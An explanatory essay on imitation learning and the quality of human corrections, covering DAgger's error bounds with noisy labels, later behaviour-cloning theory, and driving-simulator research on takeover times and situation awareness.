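# How Good Are Human Corrections of Situations an AI System Has Led People Into?

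## What it means to correct a machine in the situations it reaches

Imitation learning trains a machine to do a task by copying a person. In the simplest version, the person does the task, a computer records what they did in each situation, and a learning algorithm fits a rule to the recordings. In other versions, the machine acts first, and a person, the supervisor, then labels, corrects or takes over in whatever situation it has reached. Engineers train robots and driving software this way, and people who rate a language model's answers are doing something related. All of this depends on good corrections. But the supervisor didn't choose the situation and may have had only a moment to take it in, so researchers have to measure how good the corrections are.

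### Why demonstrations leave gaps

A car can learn to steer using a camera that films the road and a neural network that turns each image into a steering angle. The system's policy is the learned rule it uses to choose an action in each situation. The state is everything about the current situation that matters for what to do next, such as the car's position in the lane, its heading and speed, the bend ahead, and the cyclist on the right. In a demonstration, a person does the whole task, so the person's own actions determine which states the car reaches.

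Suppose a competent driver records fifty hours of driving to train a network. The driver stays near the middle of the lane, so nearly every image shows the road from there. The trained network will make small errors, and one of them leaves the car a little too far to the right. The next image differs slightly from anything in the recordings, so the next steering angle is slightly worse and the car moves further over. A few seconds later it is heading for the verge, and the recordings contain no example of that state. *A Survey of End-to-End Driving* (2020) calls this mismatch between the states in training and the states in use by its usual name, distribution shift.

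Systems that learn to drive by copying people have had this problem from the start. Around 1990, Pomerleau trained a network to steer a converted van and noted, in *Rapidly Adapting Artificial Neural Networks for Autonomous Navigation*, that a person who steers down the centre of the road never shows the network how to recover from being off it. Bojarski, Del Testa and colleagues at the chip maker NVIDIA reported in *End to End Learning for Self-Driving Cars* (2016) that a car trained only on human driving "will slowly drift off the road". Rowe, Girgis and colleagues, in *Scaling Self-Play for End-to-End Driving* (2026), call copying human driving logs the dominant way of training such systems, and argue that collecting more logs does not by itself remove the weakness. That seems right, since more good driving would mostly add examples of the car in the middle of the lane.

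Both of the earlier teams got around this by calculating corrections from geometry, so nobody had to judge the off-centre positions. Pomerleau's software shifted and rotated each camera image to produce fourteen more, as if the van stood up to 1.25 metres to one side or pointed up to six degrees off, and calculated the steering that would bring it back to the driver's path. Bojarski and colleagues added side cameras and labelled the displaced views with steering that would return the car to its place within two seconds. Geometry works for keeping to a lane, but it doesn't help much when there is a cyclist at the verge or a robot has knocked over the cup it should have picked up, because somebody then has to work out the right action.

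### The DAgger loop

The standard procedure for asking somebody is DAgger, short for dataset aggregation, which Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, introduced. For the learning car it goes like this:

1. A person drives. The computer stores each state together with the person's action in it, and training on these pairs produces a first policy.
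2. The car drives under that policy and gets into whatever states its errors lead to.
3. An expert goes through those states and gives, for each one, the action they would have taken. Forty centimetres from the verge and pointing at it, the label might be a firm turn to the left.
4. The new pairs join the old ones in a single dataset.
5. Training on the whole dataset produces the next policy, and the process returns to step 2.

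Round *i* adds the set {(*s*, π\*(*s*))} to the training data, where *s* runs over the states visited in that round and π\* is the expert. *An Introduction to Deep Reinforcement and Imitation Learning* (2025) describes the expert's job as deciding whether they agree with the learner's action and, if they don't, saying what it should have done. After a fixed number of rounds, the engineers keep the policy that does best in validation. Ross and colleagues prove a performance guarantee for this loop, and the guarantee depends partly on how closely the learner can match the expert in the visited states.

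In a mixed version, the car follows the expert's action with probability β at each time step and the learner's action otherwise, and β falls from round to round. In the simplest version, β is 1 in the first round and 0 from then on, so the expert's labels never move the car after the first round.

The expert need not be human. In one test, on a Mario video game, Ross and colleagues used a planning program with full access to the game's internal state. Rowe and colleagues used a teacher policy that had learned to drive by trial and error in a simulator. Such a program computes its answer from the current state, regardless of how that state came about, but a person's answer may also depend on what led to it.

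### Three forms of feedback

On-policy feedback is human feedback on states or outputs that the current policy produced. It takes three main forms, which put the person in very different positions.

The simplest version of DAgger calls for retroactive labels, which a person gives by working through a recording after the drive is over. *Comparing Human-Centric and Robot-Centric Sampling for Robot Deep Learning from Demonstrations* (Laskey, Chuck and colleagues, 2016) describes a similar process, in which participants taught a robot arm to push one object clear of a cluster. They watched a video of the arm's attempt at half speed and used a mouse to enter the movement it should have made, while an overlay showed them how large a movement they were asking for. People labeling a recording have time to think, because nothing happens while they decide and the researchers can slow the video down.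 But they can't see the effect of their corrections. If they enter a left turn for the car, the next frame still shows it drifting right, because the recording follows what the policy did. If the turn was too sharp, they never find out. They have to imagine how the car would have responded, and then label the next state, which their own correction would have prevented.

Recordings of some machines are easier to relabel than others. Wu, Shentu and colleagues (2025) point out in *RoboCopilot* that a person can relabel a recorded drive or drone flight fairly easily with a wheel or joystick. They see no obvious way to relabel a recording of a two-armed robot handling objects, because there are too many joints to specify and the objects react in complicated ways.

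In a human-gated takeover, the person watches the system live and decides both when to take control and when to hand it back. If the data are used for training, the takeover counts as an intervention. *HG-DAgger* (Kelly, Sidrane and colleagues, 2018) introduced a training method based on such takeovers. The expert in the test car took over by turning the steering wheel and returned control by pressing a button, and the computer stored labels only while the expert was driving. The expert sees the effect of a correction at once and can adjust it if the first turn was too sharp. The method was designed to provide this feedback because people rely on it when they control a machine. Under the coin-toss version of DAgger, the car obeys some of the driver's inputs and ignores others, which feels like lag in the steering and may change how the person drives. In Wu and colleagues' system, the operator's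 control arms move in step with the robot's while the policy runs, so they are already in position when the operator takes over.

Deciding whether to intervene takes time, and the car keeps moving while the supervisor makes up their mind. Some systems send a takeover request, a signal for the person to take control. The time budget is the time between that request and the moment when it is too late to act. The takeover time, which driving researchers have measured in many experiments, runs from the request or critical event to the first deliberate control input, and it has to fit within the time budget. The drifting car sends no request, so the supervisor has to notice the error unaided. An error that comes without warning like this is called a silent failure. Kelly and colleagues concede in a footnote that their method doesn't suit domains where the expert can't quickly spot and react to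 danger.

Rating finished outputs requires the least from a person, who judges a complete answer from a language model or a replay of an entire trip. *Improving While Deployed* (Ren, Zeng et al., 2026) mentions two common ways of learning from such judgments. Direct preference optimization (DPO) uses pairs in which one response was preferred to the other, and Kahneman-Tversky optimization (KTO) uses single outputs that somebody marked as desirable or undesirable. Ratings are on-policy only if the current policy produced the outputs, and many stored ratings are of another model's outputs. Because the process has finished, only the rater's workload limits their time. Raters supply no action, so they can't see the effect of a correction. If a car's trip ended on the verge, a bad rating doesn't show where the trip went wrong or what the car should have done there.

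### Situation awareness and the loop

A supervisor correcting a machine may lack what human-factors research, the study of how people work with machines, calls situation awareness. Mica Endsley defined it as perceiving the elements of one's surroundings, comprehending what they mean, and projecting "their status in the near future". The National Academies' *Human-AI Teaming* (2022) numbers these as levels 1, 2 and 3. In the drifting car, level 1 is noticing that the white line on the right is closer than it was. Level 2 is understanding that the system is drifting and isn't about to correct itself. Level 3 is anticipating that the wheels will reach the verge in about two seconds. A driver who glances up can reach level 1 without level 2, for example by seeing the line clearly but mistaking the movement for a deliberate swing around a pothole. A good correction also needs level 3, because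 the right amount of steering depends on where the car will be once it responds.

A person is out of the loop when they have stopped controlling a process and no longer follow it closely. The loop is a control loop, in which a controller senses, acts and senses the result. Merat, Seppelt and colleagues (2018), a working group from universities, public agencies and carmakers, found that their members disagreed about what “out of the loop” meant, and proposed definitions in *The “Out-of-the-Loop” concept in automated driving*. A driver is in the loop when in physical control and monitoring the situation, on the loop when monitoring without physical control, and out of the loop when not monitoring, even if they are holding the wheel. The group treats these states as regions of a continuum.

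Kelly and colleagues' method needs a supervisor who stays on the loop. Whether people can do that through an hour of uneventful driving is a separate question. The terms fit someone who labels recordings less well, because the recorded process has ended before they start.

The concept of being out of the loop can be used circularly. Merat and colleagues suggest that researchers can assume drivers are out of the loop if they respond worse to an impending collision than they would when driving manually. They add that researchers should also check the drivers' monitoring, for instance by tracking their eyes. This check is essential because if a late response is the only evidence that a driver was out of the loop, then being out of the loop can't explain the late response.

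### Three questions and an ideal comparison

Asking how good human corrections are combines three separate questions: whether and when the person steps in, whether the action they supply is good, and what the learner infers from it.

A single correction can be good in one respect and poor in another. Suppose a driver supervising a car that is learning to drive looks up late, takes the wheel when the tyres are almost on the grass, and steers back cleanly. The driver stepped in a couple of seconds late, but the steering was good given where the car was by then. What the car learns from this depends on the training method. If it copies the whole recording, it learns to drift and then swerve; Ren and colleagues warn that imitating takeovers directly can reinforce late responses in this way. Kelly and colleagues' scheme stores only what follows the takeover, which keeps the drift out of the data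 but gives the car no instruction for the seconds when a slight turn would have been enough. Drivers also take over when the car's plan was fine, and a car that copies them can learn to avoid a manoeuvre that was right. Even a drive without takeovers is ambiguous, because the driver may have approved of the car's driving or may not have been paying attention.

Which question matters most depends on the form of feedback. Someone who labels every state of a recording does not decide whether to step in, so the first question mostly does not apply. For a rater, the second question becomes whether the judgment is right.

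Corrections could be poor because the states are hard. Hardly anyone has practised recovering a car from the edge of the verge at speed, and Laskey and colleagues note that states resulting from earlier errors may need complicated manoeuvres that never come up when the person does the task themselves. The person could also do worse because the machine brought them there, with their hands off the wheel and no feel for how the car had been moving. A more skilled supervisor would help with hard states, while earlier warnings, or some way of keeping the person engaged, would help a person whom the machine has led there.

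To separate the effect of a state from the effect of how a person reached it, an experiment would compare the same person's responses in the same state, reached once by their own actions and once by the machine's. Position, heading, speed and traffic would be identical, so any systematic difference in the responses would come from how the person got there. DAgger's notation cannot represent such a difference, because π\*(*s*) depends only on the state.

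This experiment is hard to run. Good drivers rarely take themselves to the verge, and one who does was probably inattentive, which makes the comparison unfair. Drivers who are told to go there expect it, and those who meet the state a second time have had practice. People are also inconsistent when no machine is involved. *Interactive Imitation Learning in Robotics based on Simulations* (2022), a thesis, observes that people act on memory as well as on the current state, so they may behave differently when the same state recurs. One pair of responses would therefore prove little, and the experimenter would need many.

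Studies tend to hold only some of this fixed. Merat and colleagues propose comparing drivers' responses after automated driving with responses in manual driving. That comes fairly close to holding everything fixed, though a driver who has been steering all along may well meet the hazard at a different speed or lane position. Laskey and colleagues had five of their participants operate the robot arm and then try to reproduce their own movements as retroactive labels. The person and the states were the same both times, but the participants' own actions had produced those states, so the exercise tests the labelling method and doesn't measure the effect of being led into a situation by a machine.

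## What the theory assumes about the person correcting

Ross and colleagues give two upper bounds on how much worse than the expert a trained policy can do, one for training on demonstrations and one for DAgger, in which the expert labels the states the learner itself reaches. The argument for labelling those states instead of collecting more demonstrations rests on these bounds. For long tasks, the DAgger bound is usually much smaller, but it relies on the expert's labels in a way that the demonstration bound doesn't.

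### The two bounds

Suppose a task lasts *T* steps and each step has a cost between 0 and 1, so the total cost of a run is at most *T*. J(π) is the average total cost of a run under the policy π, and J(π\*) is the average when the expert does the task.

For demonstrations, let *e* be the fraction of states on the expert's own runs in which the trained policy picks a different action from the expert's. Then

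J(π) ≤ J(π\*) + *T²e*

One factor of *T* arises because the policy has *T* chances to make a first mistake. The other arises because that mistake can take the car somewhere the demonstrations never went, and in the worst case every remaining step then incurs a loss of 1. Ross and colleagues cite a sequence-prediction task in which errors build up this way. A program predicts each symbol from the previous one and is wrong 1 percent of the time when given the correct previous symbol, so it should make one mistake in 100 symbols. When it has to use its own previous prediction instead, their formula gives about 29 mistakes.

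The bound behind DAgger counts errors in the states that the learner reaches, so *e* is now the fraction of those states in which it departs from the expert's action. Let *u* be the most that a single wrong action can add to the total cost if the expert takes over immediately afterwards and finishes the run. Then

J(π) ≤ J(π\*) + *uTe*

The proof starts from a run that the expert does alone, then hands the steps over to the learner one at a time, beginning with the first, until the learner does the whole run. Each handover changes the total cost only if the learner departs from the expert in that step, and then by at most *u*. Adding up *T* handovers gives *uTe*. For DAgger itself, the bound also includes a constant that doesn't grow with *T*, and *e* becomes the error of the single policy that best fits the labels from all the rounds. The number of rounds has to grow roughly in proportion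 to *uT*.

The DAgger bound depends heavily on *u*, which stays small if the expert can get the run back to normal within a few steps of a mistake. If one wrong action can ruin everything that follows, *u* approaches *T* and the DAgger bound is no better than the demonstration bound.

The expert π\* has three roles in this argument. The expert's own runs set the standard, J(π\*), the expert labels the learner's states, and in the definition of *u* the expert takes over after a mistake. A planning program can do all three equally well. A person may drive well but still give poor labels when another policy has steered the car toward the edge of the road. The theorem still holds in that case, but the learner is then close to the person's labels, which is useful only if those labels are close to good driving.

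### Letting the labels be wrong

Suppose, then, that a label in the learner's states is wrong with probability *h*. The learner departs from the label with probability *e*, so it departs from the right action with probability at most *e* + *h*, and the DAgger bound becomes

J(π) ≤ J(π\*) + *uT*(*e* + *h*)

plus the same constant as before. More data can shrink *e*. It does nothing for *h*, since a learner that fits the labels better also copies their errors better.

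For a task of 100 steps with *e* = 0.01 and *u* = 5, the demonstration bound allows an extra cost of 100² × 0.01 = 100. The DAgger bound, leaving out its constant, allows 5 × 100 × 0.01 = 5 if all labels are correct. It allows 30 if 5 percent of labels are wrong, 55 at 10 percent, and 100 at 19 percent, which equals the demonstration bound.

In general the bounds cross at *h* = *e*(*T*/*u* − 1). This value of *h* is proportional to *e*, so the better the learner copies, the fewer wrong labels it takes to cancel DAgger's advantage. With *e* = 0.001, the bounds cross at 1.9 percent. Harder recoveries also lower the crossing point. With *e* back at 0.01 and *u* at 20, it is 4 percent.

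These figures compare guarantees and don't predict how well either method would do. A bound of 100 guarantees nothing when 100 is the worst possible result, and a policy trained on demonstrations might do far better. The example also uses the same *e* for two different sets of states, treats the demonstrations as faultless, and counts a slightly soft turn as no better than a turn the wrong way.

We can also account for the same errors by letting π\* stand for the rule that the labels follow. Suppose the labels are right along the good path and wrong away from it. J(π\*) is then as low as before, because anyone who follows the rule from the start never leaves the path. But *u* is larger, because after one wrong action the rule no longer brings the car back. In the worst case *u* reaches *T*, and the bound again contains the *T²* that DAgger was supposed to remove.

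People's labels can still be good. In one of Ross and colleagues' tests, a human expert labeled images from a racing game with the correct steering. The game's track floats in space, so the kart can fall off. Training on extra laps of demonstration brought no improvement, but after 15 rounds of DAgger, with about a thousand labels each, the kart had stopped falling off. The test covered only one track at a fixed speed, with a simple linear controller.

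### Errors that average out and errors that don't

How much *h* matters depends on the kind of errors it includes. Suppose that in some state seven in ten labels are "left", the correct answer, and the other three are scattered over the alternatives. A learner that sees many similar states will settle on "left", and the wrong labels will only slow it down. Laskey and colleagues' formal model allows for such errors as zero-mean noise, and in their grid-world simulation learners did average out randomly scrambled labels. The *h* in the bound should therefore count only the states where a wrong answer remains the most common even with many labels.

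Averaging does not remove the error caused by delay. Suppose the right amount of steering is proportional to the car's distance from the middle of the lane, the car is drifting outwards at 40 centimetres a second, and the person's labels lag by half a second. When the car is 60 centimetres out, it gets the label for 40 centimetres, which is a third too weak. The same error recurs each time, so the average of a thousand such labels is also a third too weak. Late takeovers have a similar effect. *Improving Policy Learning from Delayed Interventions* (2026) points out that they teach a robot to escape trouble but not to prevent it.

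Schrum, Hedlund and Gombolay (2021), in *Improving Robot-Centric Learning from Demonstration via Personalized Embeddings*, assume that real people's errors are mostly of this kind, which is an empirical question. They describe each person by a corrective style (late or early, too strong or too weak) and assume that the style carries over from one task to the next. Using labels from 34 people in a driving simulator, they trained a neural network to predict how far each label was from a computed ideal, and it removed much of the error. Purely random errors would have been harder to predict, but the network received a stretch of neighbouring labels at once, so it could have smoothed away some random error too. The code the network learned for each person also correlated with that person's measured tendencies, which is better evidence for styles.

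### Correct labels, wrong road

Laskey and colleagues prove that in some tasks DAgger can settle on a worse policy than learning from demonstrations would, even when every corrective label is right.

The paper introduces the idea with a racing car that comes to a fork, where one road is paved and the other is a muddy track with obstacles. A first policy, trained on a handful of demonstrations, happens to take the track. The supervisor marks that choice as wrong once, then labels the rest of the run. On the track, the car drives about as well as the conditions allow, and its actions mostly match the supervisor's labels, so the policy looks fine when measured over the whole run.

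The proof uses a simplified version with three decisions per run and only two policies to choose from, "always left" and "always right". Left is correct at the first fork, but a car that tries to go left ends up on the right-hand road a quarter of the time. At the two remaining junctions, the correct turn is left on the left-hand road and right on the right-hand road. "Always left" therefore makes half a mistake per run on average, and "always right" makes exactly one.

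Training picks the direction with more labels. A demonstration is left-left-left three times in four and left-right-right otherwise, so left gets more labels in the long run. DAgger begins with *m* demonstrations. If more than three quarters of them happen to end up on the right-hand road, the first policy is "always right", and each run under it collects one label for left and two for right. The majority for right then grows with every round, and even infinite data won't reverse it.

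The theorem shows that the chance of this is at least a constant times e<sup>−*m*</sup>, where e is the base of natural logarithms. The chance is at least 25 percent with one starting demonstration, 1.6 percent with five and 0.04 percent with ten, so the trap is easy to avoid in this task. The trap also depends on a learner that can't represent the supervisor. A policy able to turn left at the fork and right on the muddy track would fit every label, and Laskey and colleagues suggest more expressive policies as a remedy, though these need more data. If the robot has access to a reward, another remedy is to weigh each action by how much reward it leads to.

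The result is consistent with the DAgger bound. On the right-hand road, even the better of the two policies disagrees with a third of the labels, so *e* is 1/3 and the bound guarantees very little. The example shows that assuming a small *e* means assuming that some available policy does well in all the states that early, bad policies visited.

Laskey and colleagues also ran a less contrived simulation with the same weakness. A point mass had to steer to a goal, but in one region of the map it became four times heavier and needed different steering. Demonstrations stayed in the light region, and a linear policy trained on them came to match the supervisor. DAgger's runs strayed into the heavy region, and one linear policy couldn't fit the correct labels from both regions. Demonstrations also trained better policies in their study with ten people, but the labels in that study were inconsistent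 as well, so the theorem explains at most part of the result.

### When demonstrations are enough

Foster, Block and Misra (2024) changed the demonstration side of the comparison by showing, in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, that the *T²* growth in error was due in large part to how people had analysed and trained these systems. They study training with the logarithmic loss, which is standard for language models and penalises a policy for giving the expert's action a low probability.

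Their proof bounds the chance that the learner and expert disagree anywhere in a run. Both produce the same states until they first disagree, so this chance is the same whoever is in control, and errors under the expert's control don't multiply when the learner takes over. With *n* demonstrated runs, the chance is at most of order log|Π|/*n*, where |Π| is the number of policies the learner chooses among. A run with a disagreement loses at most *T*, so the total loss is at most of order *T* log|Π|/*n*. The older analysis had an additional factor of *T* because it calculated the chance of a disagreement by adding up per-step errors over the run.

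They also prove that no interactive method can beat this in general, even if a single wrong action never adds more than 1 to the total loss. So in their setting, the gap between 100 and 5 in the worked example reflects what a per-step error rate can guarantee. It doesn't show that corrections teach more per run than demonstrations.

The theory assumes that the expert always takes the same action in the same state, that the learner can represent the expert exactly, and that the learner uses one shared policy for all steps. When experts vary their actions, demonstrations teach more slowly, but interaction still has no general advantage. The assumption of exact representation is harder for people to meet, because a human driver hears and remembers things that the car's cameras don't record. Foster and colleagues leave open most of the case where the learner can't represent the expert exactly,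 and they construct examples in which DAgger needs far fewer runs because imitating the expert is hard but learning to recover from a poor imitation is easy.

The old worry about demonstrations still applies to cars and robots, because a learner can match a discrete choice exactly but not a steering angle. *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* (Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie, 2025) proves that the error of a policy trained only on demonstrations can then grow exponentially with *T*. This can happen even in systems where disturbances die away by themselves, provided the learned policy is smooth and deterministic. More complex policies, such as ones that commit to several actions at a time, can avoid this growth, as can demonstrations that are sufficiently spread out around the usual path. If the system is unstable, no method that learns only from the expert's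 runs can avoid exponential error in the worst case.

*Interactive and Hybrid Imitation Learning* (Li and Zhang, 2024) also replies to Foster and colleagues, counting labelled states instead of the demonstrated runs they count. Its version of DAgger asks for one label per round, on a state picked at random from the latest run. Let *C* be the effort a label takes relative to one step of a demonstration. The guarantee for this method beats the one for demonstrations when *C* is well below *R*/*u*, where *R* is the highest total reward a run can get. In the worked example *R*/*u* is 100/5, so the guarantee would still be better if a label took several times as much effort as a demonstrated step. On several simulated walking and running tasks, the interactive learner matched or beat demonstrations with half as many labels.

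Viano, Moulin and colleagues (2026), in *When Does On-Policy Interaction Help?*, find that interaction has a further benefit for learners too simple to copy the expert. With interaction, the learner only needs to be able to represent how good each action is under the expert's policy, which may be much simpler than the policy itself. They prove that this is not enough in general when the learner has only demonstrations.

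Both papers assume an expert who, when asked about a state, returns exactly the action they would take there. Li and Zhang's *C* covers the labeller's time but not the chance that the label is wrong.

### Experts who make mistakes

Sriraman, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Behavior Cloning is Not All You Need*, do let the expert make mistakes, and their result favours corrections. Their expert takes the right action with probability 1 − η at each step and otherwise makes an error drawn from some distribution. The learner aims to do as well as the expert would without the errors. The number of runs needed can grow exponentially with *T* if the learner has only demonstrations, but it grows only polynomially, roughly as *T²* in their general guarantee, if the expert labels the learner's own runs.

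When a demonstrator makes a mistake, it changes the states that follow. At an error rate of 5 percent per step, the chance of completing 100 steps without a mistake is 0.95¹⁰⁰, or about 1 in 170. A wrong label on a recording doesn't affect the next state, so the person labeling can still get the next one right.

This seems to contradict the worked example, where label errors erased DAgger's advantage. The two differ in where the expert errs, because Sriraman and colleagues compare demonstrations and labels at the same η, while the example added *h* only in the learner's states. If people make about as many mistakes when demonstrating as when correcting, their mistakes are a reason to prefer corrections. If they make many more when correcting, because the states are hard or because the machine brought them there, the exponential advantage no longer follows.

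The learner also has to know what the errors look like to discount them. Otherwise, two different experts with different error habits can give identical labels, and no amount of data will tell them apart. Sriraman and colleagues find a condition that avoids this for an expert whose error-free behaviour is deterministic. Let η be the error rate and ρ the largest share of the errors that can fall on any one action. The right action gets at least 1 − η of the labels and a wrong one gets at most ηρ, so the right action is the most common label whenever η(1 + ρ) < 1. If the errors are spread evenly over ten actions, ρ = 0.1 and the learner can recover the right action even when the error rate is close to 90 percent. If all the errors fall on the same wrong action, the rate has to stay below one half. In states where responding half a second late makes the label wrong, a person correcting a drifting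 car may give the same wrong label nearly every time, and the condition then fails.

In one experiment, Sriraman and colleagues trained a small language model to add 31 numbers step by step, using a more capable model that they had corrupted as the expert. The expert had a 20 percent chance of an error at each step, and once the text contained an error, it produced only noise. The training method was on-policy distillation, in which a "student" model writes text and a "teacher" model, here the corrupted expert, gives feedback on each piece of it. In the standard form, where the student picks its words partly at random, it learned nothing from more than a million queries. When the student always wrote its most probable next word, it reached perfect accuracy. The researchers suggest that random choices lead the student into text where the feedback is less informative. If so, the same expert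 can be a good or a bad corrector depending on which situations the learner gets into.

Uncorrupted machine teachers show a milder version of the problem. *Are Full Rollouts Necessary for On-Policy Distillation?* (2026) found that in a simple navigation task, the teacher's feedback was reliable near the routes the teacher would take and noisier further away. According to *Meet Students Where They Are* (2026), a teacher model's feedback also becomes less reliable on text that a student wrote, especially as that text gets longer. Its remedy is to train the teacher first, by having it continue the student's unfinished attempts and rewarding correct final answers. These teachers don't have slow reactions or lapses of attention, so some of the *h* in human corrections probably comes from the states themselves and would remain even if the supervisor were perfectly alert.

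### When the person chooses whether to step in

Some methods for human-gated takeovers learn only from the supervisor's decision to step in, by training the policy to avoid being interrupted. Pronovost, Khetarpal and Srinivasa (2026), in *The Geometry of Learning to Avoid Interventions*, work out what this requires, describing the supervisor by a function φ(*s*, *a*), the probability of stepping in when the system takes action *a* in state *s*. If the supervisor steps in whenever the system departs from the best action, only the best policy avoids interruption. If the supervisor objects to just one bad action in one state, many policies avoid interruption, including useless ones.

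In an example from Pronovost and colleagues, a supervisor stops a simulated lander whenever it descends too fast near the ground. A policy trained only to avoid being stopped learned to stay away from the ground. They got the lander to land by also keeping the new policy close to an earlier one that was already somewhat competent at the task.

In the theory, φ depends only on the present state and action, so the supervisor reacts instantly. Some of the simulations add a human reaction delay, and the penalty then falls on whatever the lander is doing when the supervisor reacts.

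## Driving experiments on how long people take to act and to understand

The supervisors in the theory respond instantly or after a fixed delay. Real people need time to notice, decide and move, and human-factors researchers have measured that time in well over a hundred experiments, nearly all in driving simulators. These experiments can show when a person steps in and how much the person has understood by then, but the cars in them don't learn from their drivers.

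### The usual experiment

Liang, Kästle and colleagues (2025), in *Multidimensional Assessment of Takeover Performance in Conditionally Automated Driving*, ran a typical experiment with 57 drivers in a simulator that had a steering wheel, pedals and three large screens. The car drove itself along a two-lane motorway while the driver did a memory task, watching a blue box change position and pressing a button when it returned to where it had been a set number of steps earlier. Between 30 and 60 seconds into the run, three beeps and a text message signalled the driver to take over, when the car was seven seconds from hitting a crash scene ahead. The driver had to take control, change lanes to get past and hand control back. Each driver did this nine times, with varying traffic and memory-task difficulty.

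The simulated car had conditional automation, which lets drivers do something else until the car signals them to take over. Other experiments used partial automation, in which the car steers and brakes but the driver has to watch the road constantly and may get no signal when something goes wrong. Drivers using partial automation are closer to the position of someone supervising a robot that is still learning.

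After a request to take over, the driver has to notice the signal, work out what is happening, choose a response, get hands and feet to the controls, and then steer or brake. *How much time do drivers need to obtain situation awareness?* by Lu, Coster and de Winter (2017) summarizes a much-copied experiment by Gold and colleagues (2013), in which drivers looked up from their side task after 0.5 seconds on average, had their hands on the wheel after 1.5 seconds and checked a mirror after about 3 seconds. Gold's team measured takeover time until the wheel had turned by 2 degrees or the brake pedal had moved a tenth of its travel. *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions*, a review of 100 articles by Liang, Calvert and van Lint (2026), gives the averages as 2.10 seconds when drivers had a time budget of 5 seconds and 2.89 seconds when they had 7. Many of these drivers had probably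 started to steer or brake before they looked in a mirror.

### How long people take to act

In *Determinants of take-over time from automated driving* (2019), Zhang, de Winter and colleagues pooled 129 experiments with 4,556 participants. Most experiments tested several conditions, which gave 520 mean takeover times. These average 2.72 seconds and range from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds. Each is an average over a group of drivers, so individual times vary even more.

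The fastest and slowest times come from very different tasks. Drivers who only had to brake when a red stop sign appeared took 0.87 seconds on average. The slowest group saw a countdown that gave them a minute, and they took about 20 seconds.

To find out what causes such differences, Zhang and colleagues compared conditions within the same experiment, where everything else stayed the same.

| Change in conditions | Average change in mean takeover time |
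|---|---|
| A longer time budget | +1.35 s |
| A side task on a handheld device | +1.33 s |
| Eyes closed beforehand, compared with alert and unoccupied | +1.19 s |
| Other traffic on the road | +0.49 s |
| A visual side task with the hands free | +0.29 s |
| A request the driver could anticipate | −0.54 s |
| A request, compared with none | −0.58 s |
| The second takeover, compared with the first | −1.00 s |
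| A request by sound or vibration, compared with a visual one only | −1.41 s |

The figures for closed eyes, traffic, anticipation, and sound or vibration each rest on five or fewer studies. The others have more behind them.

The largest effects have little to do with how fast people can think. Drivers take over more slowly when they have more time, and Zhang and colleagues explain this with a distinction from older research on braking, between how quickly people can respond and how quickly they are motivated to. A driver with 15 seconds to spare may check the mirrors and adjust the seat first. This would also explain why the experiments found no consistent effect of age, even though some compared people of about 20 with people of about 70, and simple reactions slow between those ages. A long takeover time is therefore weak evidence that the driver couldn't have acted sooner.

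The time needed to move the hands also has a large effect. Holding a phone or tablet delays the driver by more than a second, while looking at a mounted screen adds about 0.3 seconds. In a separate experiment by Zhang and colleagues, moving the arms back to the wheel took longer than perceiving the request and thinking about it. The moving control arms in *RoboCopilot* avoid this part of the delay, but the operator still needs to see what the problem is.

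Practice makes the published average takeover times shorter than they would be for a first takeover. In 92 of the 129 experiments, the same people went through several conditions, and people are about a second faster the second time. The averages also exclude drivers who never responded, because they had no takeover time to report.

Eriksson and Stanton (2017), in *Takeover Time in Highly Automated Vehicles*, studied non-urgent takeovers. Their 26 drivers travelled at 70 miles per hour on a simulated motorway, either reading a newspaper or monitoring the car, and took control whenever the car asked them to. They needed between 1.9 and 25.7 seconds to do so, according to the University of Southampton's *‘Takeover time’ in driverless cars crucial to safety* (2017). The times were longer and more variable when drivers had been reading.

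When drivers could choose their own pace, the slowest response took more than thirteen times as long as the fastest, though these figures can't show how the same people would react in an emergency. Stanton advised designers to allow for the whole range of response times, not just the mean or median. Eriksson added that in an ordinary handover, a short lead time, such as the seven seconds common in emergency studies, could itself make drivers swerve or brake harshly.

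### Time budgets and slow responses

A budget of five seconds may be too short for some drivers, even though the mean takeover time is 2.72 seconds. Takeover times are right-skewed, so most are fairly short but there is a long tail of slow ones. Liang and colleagues stress this in their review because a budget based on the mean leaves out the people in the tail.

In one of the experiments they tabulate, young drivers with no side task took over in dense traffic after 3.52 seconds on average, with a standard deviation of 1.17 seconds. If their times followed a lognormal distribution, a common right-skewed shape, about one in ten would have taken longer than five seconds. The share could be lower if drivers had only five seconds to take over, because drivers hurry when they have to, and higher if they were reading or half asleep. Zhang and colleagues found that conditions with a longer mean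 also tend to have a wider spread, with a correlation of 0.82, so whatever slows down the average driver probably makes the slowest drivers even slower.

Researchers' recommended time budgets range from 5 to 15 seconds. Liang and colleagues subtract the average takeover time from the recommended budget in ten of these studies and get a mean buffer of 6 seconds. This is more than twice the 2.65 seconds that drivers took to make their first input. The buffer gives drivers time for everything that comes afterwards, such as finding a gap and changing lanes.

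These recommendations are less informative than they look. In eight of the eleven studies in the review's table, the recommended time budget was at least as long as the longest one the researchers had tried. A team that tests four and seven seconds and finds seven better will recommend seven, even if ten would have been better still.

More time seems to give drivers more margin. In one study from the table, takeover time rose from 2.07 to 3.47 seconds as the time budget went from 3 to 11 seconds, so drivers used less than a fifth of the extra time before acting. With a 15-second budget, they took 3.08 seconds. Liang and colleagues suggest that outcomes improve as the budget grows and then slowly get worse, because drivers find a very early request inefficient or mistake it for a false alarm. They offer this inverted U as a hypothesis for future experiments to measure. They also argue for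 budgets that adapt to the driver, which would require the car to predict takeover time before sending the request.

### Understanding comes later

A driver who turns the wheel by two degrees has begun to act but may not yet know what is on the road. In a 2017 experiment, Lu and colleagues measured this knowledge separately, using a task that involved no driving. They showed 34 people animated clips lasting 1, 3, 7, 9, 12 or 20 seconds, seen from the driver's seat of a car in the middle lane of a three-lane motorway, with four or six other cars around. After each clip, participants rebuilt its final moment on a map seen from above, placing each car and indicating its speed relative to their own.

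Maps were more accurate after longer clips. Errors in the number and position of the cars levelled off somewhere between 7 and 12 seconds, but errors in relative speed were still falling at 20 seconds. Participants also glanced at the mirrors less often as a clip went on, which fits the idea that they first took in the overall pattern and then turned to individual cars.

In Endsley's terms, the positions belong to level 1, perception. A lane change depends on level 3, anticipation, which requires knowing relative speeds. A driver who starts steering after 2.7 seconds has probably not reached level 3.

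Still, some corrections require less knowledge than the test measures. A driver can brake for a stopped lorry without knowing the speed of a car two lanes away. The test also relies on memory, so participants may have noticed a car and then forgotten it while they were placing the others.

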